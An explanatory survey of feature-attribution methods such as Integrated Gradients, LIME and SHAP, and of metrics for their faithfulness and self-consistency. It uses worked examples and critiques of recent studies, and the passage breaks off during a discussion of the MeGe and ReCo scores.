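# Self-consistency of explanation methods as a measure of their correctness

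## Feature attributions and the problem of checking them

Lenders, hospitals and many other organisations use machine-learning models that are too complex for anyone to tell from their inner workings why they made a prediction. A *feature attribution* is one of the most common ways to explain a single prediction. It gives each input feature, such as an applicant's income, a word in a review or a pixel in a scan, a number for its contribution to that prediction. The method that produces the numbers is called an *explainer*. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) illustrates the idea with a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it, which a doctor can use to judge whether to rely on the model.

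Feature attributions help only if they are correct. In the United States, a lender that turns down a loan application must state its principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo that uses attributions to pick these reasons. But nobody has a list of correct attributions for a real credit model, so the procedure's output can't be checked against one.

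Researchers have looked for substitutes, such as *self-consistency*, which is whether an explainer gives compatible explanations when the input changes slightly, when someone retrains or alters the model, or when the explainer runs again. It is not at all obvious that consistent explanations are more likely to be correct.

### How explainers produce an attribution

The model is a function f that takes d features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns a number, which for a classifier is the score of one class. An attribution is a list of d numbers, φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d). Many explainers measure each feature's contribution relative to a *baseline* x′, an input that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image or a row of average values.

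The simplest explainer is the gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. It extends the idea to a deep network by taking the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel.

A derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of the input, and this can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing that moved the output. Their own explainer, Integrated Gradients, accumulates the gradient along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input:

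IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions then add up to exactly f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, and any feature that doesn't affect the function gets an attribution of zero.

LIME, the explainer that Ribeiro and colleagues proposed, needs no access to the model's internals. It randomly switches off parts of the input, collects the model's predictions for the altered inputs, and fits a small linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to inputs closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

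SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines a feature's SHAP value as the change in the expected prediction when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added one at a time. The computation needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of features, so in practice most versions approximate them.

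Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) is for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. It takes the grids of filter responses in the last convolutional layer, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the weighted grids and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in some standard networks, which shows regions rather than individual pixels.

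Two attributions of the same prediction can differ without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show this with the model f(x) = x₁x₂ at the input (1,1). Integrated Gradients gives (½, ½) with a baseline of (0,0), but (0,1) with a baseline of (1,0), because only the second feature of the input differs from that baseline.

Fixing the baseline does not always determine which attribution is correct. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1,3), with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, while the Shapley calculation attributes half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, regard a preference between the two as somewhat subjective. When features interact, "the correct attribution" may therefore have no single meaning until someone decides what the numbers should measure.

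### A model with a known answer

For a simple enough model these difficulties disappear. Take

f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂

with a third feature, x₃, that is part of the input but has no effect on the output. At x = (1,1,1) the prediction is 4, and at a baseline of zeros it is 0. The first feature accounts for 3 of the difference, the second for 1 and the third for nothing, so the correct attribution is (3,1,0).

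The standard explainers find it. The gradient is (3,1,0) everywhere. Integrated Gradients multiplies that by the distance from the baseline, which is 1 for every feature. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP reduces to each weight times the feature's distance from its average, and with zeros in the place of the averages this gives the same answer again. LIME recovers it too if the fit carries no penalty for complexity, because the thing it approximates is already linear. (Grad-CAM does not apply, as there are no convolutional layers.)

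Whether the gradient matches the others depends on the input. They coincide at (1,1,1) with a zero baseline, but at x = (2,1,1) the gradient for the first feature is still 3, while Integrated Gradients gives 6. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) distinguish local attributions, which describe a rate of change, from global ones, which describe a total change, and advise comparing the two kinds separately.

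A second explainer always returns (0,0,1), whatever the model or input. It assigns all the attribution to the one feature that has no effect. Its answer also stays the same when we change the input, retrain the model or run the explainer again.

### Faithful or merely plausible

An explanation's *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects what the model does, and its *plausibility* is how reasonable it looks to a person. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) say that researchers often confuse the two, which they consider dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction.

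In the three-feature model, a wrong explanation can easily look more plausible than the correct one. Suppose the model scores loan applications, and that x₁ encodes the applicant's postcode, x₂ income and x₃ repayment history. The constant explainer attributes the decision entirely to repayment history, which is what a loan officer would hope to see. The correct explanation is that postcode counted three times as much as income, and repayment history did not count at all. This reveals a fault in the model that the lender badly needs to know about, but it looks like a fault in the explainer.

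A person cannot tell whether an explainer is correct just by looking at its output. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, points out that a strange heatmap may come from a bad model or a bad explainer, and a sensible one may come from a flawed explainer that happens to hide a flawed model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge the explanation, they would not need it.

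Measuring whether explanations improve people's decisions doesn't show whether the explanations are correct either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and do better at their task, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with the model's reasons.

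### Testing an attribution without an answer key

An answer key would have to describe the model, not the world. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates the features that produce the outcome in the data from the features that influence the model's prediction. Faithfulness concerns only the features that influence the prediction. If repayment history (x₃) predicts default but the loan model never learned this, x₃ belongs in the first group but not the second.

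For real models, that second list is missing. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) explains that a trained network may rely on shortcuts no person would expect, so outlining the bird in a photograph does not establish which pixels the network used to recognise it. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which proposes an explainer for tabular data, reports that the list is missing there too. The exceptions are artificial models. The benchmark *XAI-Units* (2025), for instance, uses models with specified formulas and works out the right attributions relative to a baseline, much as one can for 3x₁ + x₂.

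It is still possible to test an attribution against the model's behaviour. An attribution implies something about what will happen when features change, and anyone who can run the model can find out whether it happens. Yeh and colleagues turn this into a score, *infidelity*. Draw a random change I and subtract it from the input. The attribution implies that the output will fall by I·φ, the sum of each feature's change times its attribution. The actual fall is f(x) − f(x − I). Infidelity is the mean squared gap between the two:

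INFD(φ) = E[ ( I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )² ]

Lower scores are better, and a score of zero means that the attribution matched every change exactly. In the three-feature example, let I remove one feature at a time, chosen with equal probability, by setting it to its baseline of zero.

| Feature removed | Actual fall in f | Fall implied by (3,1,0) | Squared gap | Fall implied by (0,0,1) | Squared gap |
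|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The correct attribution has an infidelity of 0. The constant one has (9 + 1 + 1)/3 = 3.67.

*Faithfulness correlation* asks for less. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, choose sets S of a fixed number of features, set the features in each S to the baseline, and correlate the total attribution of the set with the fall in the output:

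μ_F(φ) = corr over S of ( Σ_{i∈S} φᵢ , f(x) − f(x with the features in S at baseline) )

When each set contains one feature, the correct attribution scores 1 and the constant attribution scores about −0.76. Correlation does not depend on scale, so (6,2,0) also scores 1, although it doubles every contribution and has an infidelity of 3.33. The choice between the two scores depends on whether the user needs the sizes of the contributions or only their relative pattern.

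A *deletion test* removes features in decreasing order of attribution and records how fast the prediction falls. In the example, removing the first feature under the correct attribution lowers the prediction from 4 to 1, while removing the first feature under the constant attribution leaves it at 4.

All of these scores depend on how one removes a feature. If the infidelity calculation had only removed all three features at once, (0,0,4) would have received a perfect score of zero, because its entries add up to the right total.

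Removal can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image with scrambled pixels may get a low score just because the network was never trained on images like it, and they found no empirical test that could separate this effect from a fault in the model or the explainer. Shanklin and colleagues also prove that infidelity and two other faithfulness measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

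### Self-consistency as a substitute

Self-consistency avoids some of this trouble. It is the compatibility of one explainer's outputs across inputs, models or runs that ought to give matching explanations. Measuring it requires no known correct explanations or human judges. The most common test computes the distance between the attributions for an input and for a near copy of it. This test does not require removing features, and small changes keep the input close to a realistic one, unlike deleting half an image.

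Jacovi and Goldberg trace the argument that the result should bear on faithfulness to an assumption they find behind much of the literature, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. If that holds, an explainer that gives very different explanations for two nearly identical inputs with nearly identical outputs must be wrong about at least one of them. They also describe a parallel assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so their explanations should match. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse either assumption, and the second looks doubtful when two features carry the same information, since two models can then make the same predictions from different features.

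Self-consistency is different from agreement between explainers, which is how closely, for example, LIME's output matches SHAP's for the same prediction. Agreement is often poor. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six explainers on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

High agreement would not settle much either. The online catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, passes on a warning that explainers may share the same biases, so that checking one against another gives limited evidence of correctness. An explainer can also be highly self-consistent while disagreeing with all the others, as the constant explainer is. (The "consistency" that Lundberg and Lee prove for SHAP is something else again: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much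 as before, the feature's attribution must not fall.)

Even if its assumptions hold, a self-consistency test can provide evidence against an explainer more easily than it can establish faithfulness. A single pair of near-identical inputs with conflicting explanations counts against the explainer. Jacovi and Goldberg note that establishing faithfulness this way would require checking a very large number of cases, perhaps the entire input space. Even then, the explainer that always returns (0,0,1) would pass every comparison.

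## Scoring stability when the input changes slightly

To measure input stability, an evaluator first decides how far a neighbour may lie from the original input, then either draws neighbours at random or searches for those whose attributions change most. The explainer runs on the original and on each neighbour, while the model stays fixed. The evaluator uses a distance function to compare each neighbour's attribution with the original one, then summarises these distances in one number, usually the average or maximum. Each of these choices can affect which explainer looks more stable.

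### Three standard scores

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the *local Lipschitz estimate*, named after a mathematical condition that limits how fast a function can change. It divides the change in the attribution by the change in the input, and keeps the largest ratio among all neighbours x′ within a radius ε:

L(x) = max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖₂ / ‖x′ − x‖₂

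Here ‖·‖₂ is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares.

*Maximum sensitivity*, from Yeh and colleagues, leaves out the division:

SENS_max(x) = max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

*Average sensitivity* replaces the maximum with a mean. In the version that Bhatt and colleagues define, D is any distance between attributions and the neighbours come from a distribution centred on x:

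SENS_avg(x) = E[ D(φ(x′), φ(x)) ]

For all three scores, lower values mean more stability and zero is perfect.

The model f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ shows how stability scores work. At (1,1,1), with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients returns the correct attribution, (3,1,0). If the input moves to (1.1, 0.9, 1), the correct attribution becomes (3.3, 0.9, 0). The attribution has moved by √(0.3² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.316 and the input by √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141, a ratio of about 2.24. Three other neighbours of (1,1,1) give different ratios.

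| Neighbour | Correct attribution | Change in attribution | Change in input | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.1, 0.9, 1) | (3.3, 0.9, 0) | 0.316 | 0.141 | 2.24 |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (3.3, 1, 0) | 0.300 | 0.100 | 3.00 |
| (1, 0.9, 1) | (3, 0.9, 0) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1.00 |
| (1, 1, 1.1) | (3, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.100 | 0 |

With these four neighbours, the maximum sensitivity is 0.316, the average sensitivity is 0.179 and the Lipschitz estimate is 3. No other neighbour could raise the Lipschitz estimate, because the explainer multiplies changes in the three features by 3, 1 and 0.

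The constant explainer, which always returns (0,0,1), gets a perfect 0 on all three scores. So does the gradient, because the model's rate of change is the same everywhere. Integrated Gradients scores worse than both, even though its attributions are correct. When x₁ rises by a tenth, its contribution also rises by a tenth, so a faithful account of total contributions has to change too.

*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) adapts maximum sensitivity to explanations that are sets of top features, and advises against using sensitivity alone. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say no single value of their estimate is ideal, and use it only to compare explainers.

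Their comparison found behaviour that is hard to defend. LIME and SHAP explanations were stable for a linear classifier on two-dimensional data, but varied considerably between neighbouring points for a small neural network on the same data. In another test, the researchers searched for a small change to a photograph of a dog that would disturb its gradient explanation. The network gave the same breed a probability of 0.7308 before the change and 0.7307 after it, yet the two heatmaps looked very different.

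The Lipschitz estimate divides by the distance between inputs, so it can grow without limit for some explainers. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The gradient of a single unit, max(0, x), is 0 at x = −0.001 and 1 at x = 0.001. The attribution changes by 1 over a distance of 0.002, a ratio of 500, and the ratio keeps rising as the two points approach zero from opposite sides. Maximum sensitivity for the same unit is 1. Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity because it stays finite as long as the attributions do.

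Scores computed without the division are still hard to compare across explainers because, as *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns, explainers may produce numbers of different sizes. An explainer that returned (30,10,0) instead of (3,1,0) would have ten times the sensitivity.

One remedy is to rescale every attribution to length 1 before comparing, as *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) does. In the example, this reduces the change between (3,1,0) and (3.3, 0.9, 0) from 0.316 to 0.055. But rescaling also hides real differences in size. The attribution at (2,2,1) is (6,2,0), and after rescaling it is identical to the one at (1,1,1).

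Scale still matters when a formula limits the score to a fixed range. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes an Explanation Reliability Index equal to 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after small random changes. The paper defines versions for several kinds of change, including retraining the model. With the four neighbours above, the correct explainer scores 1/1.179 ≈ 0.85. Multiplying all its attributions by ten lowers its score to about 0.36, though they convey the same information.

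### When distances and rankings disagree

People who read an attribution often care about the order of the features, or only about the first few. *Spearman correlation* compares two attributions by rank. It is 1 if they put the features in the same order and −1 if one order reverses the other. *Top-k overlap* is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two attributions have in common.

These measures can contradict Euclidean distance completely. Suppose the original attribution is (0.50, 0.21, 0.20, 0.09), and compare two possible attributions for a neighbour.

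| Neighbour's attribution | Euclidean distance | Spearman correlation | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.20, 0.21, 0.09) | 0.014 | 0.8 | 1/2 |
| (0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01) | 0.467 | 1 | 1 |

One attribution only swaps two nearly tied features, while the other raises the leading feature's share from half of the total to nine tenths. The first is over thirty times closer to the original by distance, but the second matches it better by rank. A lender who tells rejected applicants the two main reasons for the decision would notice the swap, because one of the reasons changes. An analyst checking whether the model relies too heavily on one feature would be more worried by the leading feature's growth.

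The two rank measures can also give conflicting results. If the second- and third-ranked features in a 20-feature attribution swap places, the Spearman correlation is still 0.998, but the top-2 overlap is only one half. A change near the top affects the correlation less as the number of features grows.

Measuring only the rank order of features can miss other instability in an explanation. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) used SHAP to explain models that detect attacks on internet-connected devices from 39 features of network traffic. When the input changed slightly, the explanations of XGBoost, a model that adds decision trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones, kept nearly the same ranking. But more of their top features were replaced, and the sizes of their attributions changed more, than in the explanations of a random forest, which averages many independently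 grown trees.

### An index that gives top features more weight

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, designed a score for business users, who they assume will look mainly at the top few reasons. Their *Credibility Index via Explanation Stability* ranks the M features by the absolute size of their original attributions, and gives the feature with rank r a weight of

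w = (1/r) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M)

With 20 features, the top five have 63.5% of the weight, compared with 25% under equal weighting. The index adds up the weighted changes in the attributions, averages this total over the neighbours to get D̄, and compares it with the weighted size of the original explanation:

CIES(x) = max( 0, 1 − D̄ / Σⱼ wⱼ|φⱼ(x)| )

A score of 1 means nothing changed, and 0 means the changes were at least as large as the explanation. In the three-feature example, the weights are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. The move from (3, 1, 0) to (3.3, 0.9, 0) is a weighted change of 2.1/11. The original explanation has a weighted size of 21/11, so the index is 0.9. Multiplying every attribution by ten leaves the index at 0.9, which is an advantage over raw sensitivity.

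Văduva and colleagues tested the index on three public datasets, about telecom customers who might leave, German loan applicants and employees who might resign. On each dataset, they trained four tree-based models (a random forest and the gradient-boosted models XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) twice, once on the original data and once after using SMOTE, which adds synthetic examples of the rarer outcome. For each of the 24 combinations, they explained 100 test cases with exact SHAP values and drew 20 neighbours per case, with noise of about 3% of each numerical feature's value.

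The average index ranged from 0.700 to 0.973. LightGBM had the lowest score, on the employee data with synthetic examples; without them it scored 0.936. The synthetic examples also lowered the random forest's score on that dataset, from 0.936 to 0.772, but barely changed its score on the telecom data. An average can include very unstable cases. With synthetic examples, LightGBM's scores for individual employees ranged from 0 to 0.89.

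The table shows each model's index averaged over all datasets, the same index with equal weights, and a Lipschitz score converted to 1/(1 + L) so that higher is better.

| Model | Index with top features weighted more | Index with equal weights | Converted Lipschitz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.927 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
| CatBoost | 0.924 | 0.892 | 0.307 |
| LightGBM | 0.863 | 0.803 | 0.144 |
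| XGBoost | 0.848 | 0.766 | 0.159 |

The evidence that the weighting helps is weak. Văduva and colleagues claim better discriminative power because a significance test distinguished the weighted index from the equally weighted one in all 24 combinations. This shows that the two indices give different values, but not that the weighted one is better. Both rank the four models in the same order, and the gap between the best and the worst is wider with equal weights (0.133 against 0.079). The weighted index was also higher in every combination, making explanations look more stable, because the top features had changed less, relative to their size, than the rest.

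CatBoost nearly ties with the random forest on the index but falls far behind it in the Lipschitz column. Văduva and colleagues attribute this to a few unimportant features with volatile attributions, which dominate a worst-case score but barely affect a weighted average. This is plausible, but the two scores differ in other ways. The Lipschitz score does not adjust for the size of the attributions. It also divides by the distance between inputs, and a tree model's attributions can jump when a feature crosses a threshold where a tree splits the data. A neighbour just across a threshold can therefore produce an enormous ratio.

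### Noise size, sample count and realistic neighbours

More noise generally lowers the score. When Văduva and colleagues raised the noise from 1% to 10% on the telecom data with synthetic examples, the random forest's index fell from 0.979 to 0.920 and LightGBM's from 0.882 to 0.761, but the order of the four models stayed the same. The stable order is reassuring for comparisons between models, but the falling scores undermine any fixed pass mark. Văduva and colleagues treat scores above 0.8 as highly credible, and LightGBM passes with 1% noise but fails with 5%, where it scores 0.797.

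The right amount of noise depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. If the noise is too small to push any feature across a threshold in a decision tree, the explanation cannot change and looks perfectly stable. Large noise makes the perturbed input a different case, so a faithful explanation should change. To allow for this, some measures divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's prediction instead of the change in the input.

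Stability scores sometimes hardly differ between explainers. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, trained networks to recognise the decade of a global temperature map, and scored the explanations with the Lipschitz estimate and with average sensitivity divided by the size of the input. They rescaled both scores so that 0 means no better than a random explanation and 1 means perfect stability. For the first network they studied, every explainer scored between 0.85 and 0.93, perhaps partly because random explanations are easy to outperform. Averaging explanations over noisy copies of the map or the network did not significantly improve the scores. Bommer and colleagues suspect that the natural variability of climate data makes it hard to choose a useful noise level.

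Drawing more neighbours makes an average more precise, but it can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged. In the three-feature example, an evaluator who tried only (1.1, 0.9, 1) would report a Lipschitz estimate of 2.24 instead of 3. Published maximums are therefore hard to compare. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* uses 50 neighbours within a radius of 0.1, whereas *NoiseGrad* (2021) uses 10 within a radius of 0.2.

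Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had the same problem within one study. They used an optimisation algorithm to search for the worst neighbour, allowing 200 evaluations for most explainers but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A shorter search tends to miss the worst case, so it should have made LIME and SHAP look more stable than they are. The uneven search therefore can't explain the study's conclusion that explainers of this kind, which work by altering the input, are less stable than gradient-based ones.

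Evaluators try to save computation because the amount required grows quickly. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) calculates this amount for explainers that, like Integrated Gradients, follow a path from a baseline. Testing 100 images, with 50 neighbours each and 200 steps along the path, takes a million forward and backward passes through the network.

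Neighbours also have to be plausible inputs. A little noise on every pixel leaves a photograph recognisable, but many tabular features, such as marital status, are categories that can't change slightly. Adding noise to each feature independently can also create impossible combinations, such as an applicant whose monthly income rises while annual income falls. The model may behave erratically on such inputs, as it may when features are removed, and a faithful explanation would then be erratic too.

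For COMPAS, a dataset of categorical features describing criminal defendants, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare each defendant only with other real defendants from a test set of about 600, rather than with invented inputs. They acknowledge that this is a weaker test. Bhatt and colleagues also use real data points, but only those that get the same prediction as the original. With either approach, an unusual case may have few or no neighbours.

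Tolay generates neighbours by changing only selected continuous features, within limits taken from the data. It keeps a neighbour only if the predicted class stays the same and the model's confidence in an attack changes by no more than 0.05.

Văduva and colleagues leave categorical features unchanged and make the noise proportional to each feature's value, to imitate rounding and reporting errors. However, their published algorithm adds the noise after scaling the data. If the scaling sets each feature's average to zero, as common methods do, a customer with average monthly charges gets almost no noise on that feature, while one with unusual charges gets much more.

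### Running the explainer again on the same input

Some methods produce different explanations for the same input. LIME draws a new random sample of altered inputs on each run, so its coefficients can change. Versions of SHAP that estimate Shapley values by sampling have the same problem. The gradient and the exact version of SHAP for tree models produce the same result on every run.

This run-to-run variation affects input-stability scores. Suppose an explainer's three attributions each vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two runs on the same input will typically differ by about 0.12 in Euclidean distance. If the evaluator compares an input with a neighbour only 0.01 away, random variation alone produces a Lipschitz ratio of about 12, four times the true value in the three-feature example. The evaluator can find out how much of a score comes from random variation by explaining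 the original input several times and comparing the results.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, study the variation directly. They run an explainer many times on one input, which gives each feature a distribution of attributions instead of a single number. If the distributions of two features overlap heavily, their order in any one explanation is partly luck. The *separability* of two distributions p and q is

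d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The separation between two features is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is *k-stable* if k is the largest number of top features that are all separated from one another by at least a chosen threshold, which Conti and colleagues set at 0.9.

For two bell-shaped distributions with the same standard deviation σ and a gap Δ between their averages, they derive

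d = (2Φ(z) − 1) / Φ(z), with z = Δ/(2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. To reach 0.9, the gap has to be about 2.7 standard deviations. Suppose a randomised explainer returns (3,1,0) on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for each feature. The features that average 3 and 1 have a separability of 0.98, but those that average 1 and 0 reach only 0.81. The explanation is 2-stable: one can rely on the order of x₁ and x₂, but not on x₂ coming ahead of x₃.

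Conti and colleagues took 50 cases from each of four tabular datasets and ran LIME, SHAP, DiCE and a random explainer 50 times on every case. For a random forest, SHAP's k was higher than LIME's in every case on two of the datasets. On the other two, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's in 96% and 74% of cases, while LIME's was at least as high as SHAP's in 16% and 36%. Fewer runs gave similar results, except that five runs overstated separability on one dataset.

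Separability is not evidence of correctness either, as Conti and colleagues acknowledge. An explainer that always returned (0, 0.5, 1) would be 3-stable for the example model, the highest possible score, even though it would rank the features in exactly the reverse order. An accurate explainer can also get a low score when two features contribute almost equally, because even a little random variation makes their distributions overlap.

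Run-to-run variation can also change how many features an explanation shows. Some systems list features until their attributions add up to a set share of the total. *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) proves that the list's length stays the same with probability at least 1 − ε if the variances of the listed features sum to no more than εδ²/2, where δ is the margin by which the list's total exceeds the cut-off, and by which it would fall short with one feature fewer. For a margin of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, four listed features could each have a standard deviation of at most about 0.008. The proof assumes that the attributions vary independently and always sum to 1. Both assumptions can hold only if the attributions don't vary at all, so the bound is best read as a rough guide.

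SHAP's lead over LIME does not hold in every test of input stability. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) measured average and maximum sensitivity on 32 datasets, with 20 neighbours per case, and found LIME more stable. They grouped the results by how well the models predicted, and LIME had the lower average sensitivity in every group. In one typical group it scored 0.181, against 1.362 for Kernel SHAP, a version of SHAP that estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered inputs. Small differences in these results deserve little weight, because in some groups LIME's maximum sensitivity is slightly below its average, which is impossible if both come from the same neighbours. That discrepancy is much too small to explain the gap between LIME and Kernel SHAP.

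A likelier explanation is that the studies tested different things under the same name. Pereira and colleagues gave Kernel SHAP 200 samples per explanation on datasets that averaged more than 90 features, so much of Kernel SHAP's sensitivity may be run-to-run variation. On two of the datasets that Conti and colleagues used, SHAP had enough samples to return nearly the same attributions on every run. Văduva and colleagues, who used exact SHAP values, found SHAP more stable than LIME under small input changes. For the random forest on the original telecom data, the index was 0.954 with SHAP and 0.829 with LIME.

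## Scoring explanations when the model changes

A lender that regularly retrains its model would like the reasons it gives applicants to stay much the same as long as its decisions do. But if someone replaced the model's learned parameters with random numbers, the reasons ought to change, because the model would no longer contain anything learned from lending data. Researchers have built tests on both expectations. *Cross-model consistency* is the similarity of an explainer's outputs across models trained separately for the same task, and higher similarity earns a better score. The *parameter randomisation test* compares an explainer's outputs before and after learned parameters are replaced with random ones, and high similarity counts against the explainer.

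The constant explainer, which returns (0,0,1) for every model, shows why the second test is useful. It has perfect cross-model consistency but fails the randomisation test.

### Guessing which model an explanation came from

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained the same type of model several times. Between runs they changed only the random seed, the order of the training examples or the dropout rate (the share of a network's units that training switches off at random). They then explained each version's predictions on the same test inputs.

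To compare two versions, a and b, they trained a simple classifier (logistic regression) to look at an attribution and guess which version it came from. If the classifier's accuracy is M, the *separability* of the two versions is

S(a,b) = 2 × |M(a,b) − 0.5|

and the consistency score is 1 minus the average separability over all α pairs:

C = 1 − Σ S(a,b) / α

Consistency is 1 when the classifier can only guess, and so is right half the time, and 0 when it is always right. For four small networks that recognise handwritten digits, trained from different seeds, the classifier's accuracy was between 97.3% and 97.9% for every pair. An accuracy of 97.5% means a separability of 0.95 and a consistency of 0.05.

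Most neural networks scored poorly. With SHAP as the explainer, ResNet18, a deep image network, had a consistency of 0 on the digits, although every version classified about 99% of them correctly. DenseNet-121, used to detect signs of fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, scored 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with Integrated Gradients, so the result depends on the explainer as well as the model.

A support vector machine classifier scored 0.94 on the digits. Training one solves an optimisation problem with a single best solution, so the seed and the order of the examples hardly affect the result. Its explanations were consistent because the retrained models were nearly identical, so the score is weak evidence that SHAP explained any of them correctly.

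The score measures how easily a classifier can detect a difference between explanations, not how large the difference is. If one model's explanation were always (3, 1, 0) and the other's always (3, 1, 0.01), the difference wouldn't matter to a reader, but a classifier could tell them apart every time and the consistency would be 0. This is more likely with images, because a classifier can use small differences in any of hundreds of pixels.

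The classifier also receives the explanations without their inputs. Suppose one model's explanation is (1,0) for half the inputs and (0,1) for the rest, and the other model's explanations are reversed. The explanations conflict on every input, but both models produce the same mixture, so the classifier can do no better than chance and the consistency is a perfect 1.

Watson and colleagues tried to find out whether the explainer or the models caused the inconsistency. They computed the infidelity and sensitivity of the SHAP explanations and compared these with the consistency scores. The correlations were weak, 0.4 for infidelity and −0.3 for sensitivity. Since high infidelity is bad, the first figure suggests, if anything, that the more consistent explanations were slightly less faithful. But the comparison covers only about ten types of model on two datasets, and infidelity depends on the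 scale of each model's output. They conclude that if the explanations are faithful, the inconsistency must come from the models, but a weak correlation can't establish that the explanations are faithful.

### MeGe and ReCo

*How Good is your Explanation?* (Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2020) introduces two scores that compare models' explanations of the same input and account for whether the models classified it correctly.

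One test splits the data into five equal parts and trains five models, each on four of the parts, so that each input x is unseen by one model and in the training data of the other four. It compares the explanation of x from the model that has not seen it with the explanation from each of the others. It skips pairs of models that both trained on x, because they might agree simply by memorising it. The distance between two explanations is 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is the Spearman correlation between their attributions.

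Fel and colleagues then sort the distances into two groups. If both models classified x correctly, the distance goes into S⁼, where it ought to be small. If only one was correct, it goes into S^≠, where it ought to be large, on the principle that one explanation should not account for two contradictory predictions. They discard cases where both models were wrong.

*Mean generalisability*, or MeGe, uses only the first group:

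MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance in S⁼)

*Relative consistency*, or ReCo, measures how well some threshold γ separates the groups:

ReCo = max over γ of [ (share of distances up to γ that belong to S⁼) + (share of distances above γ that belong to S^≠) − 1 ]

The best possible value of both scores is 1. Suppose S⁼ contains the distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, and S^≠ contains 0.4 and 0.7. The average in S⁼ is 0.25, so MeGe is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Computing ReCo requires trying each threshold.

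| Threshold | Share up to the threshold from S⁼ | Share above it from S^≠ | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/1 | 2/5 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 4/5 | 1/1 | 0.80 |

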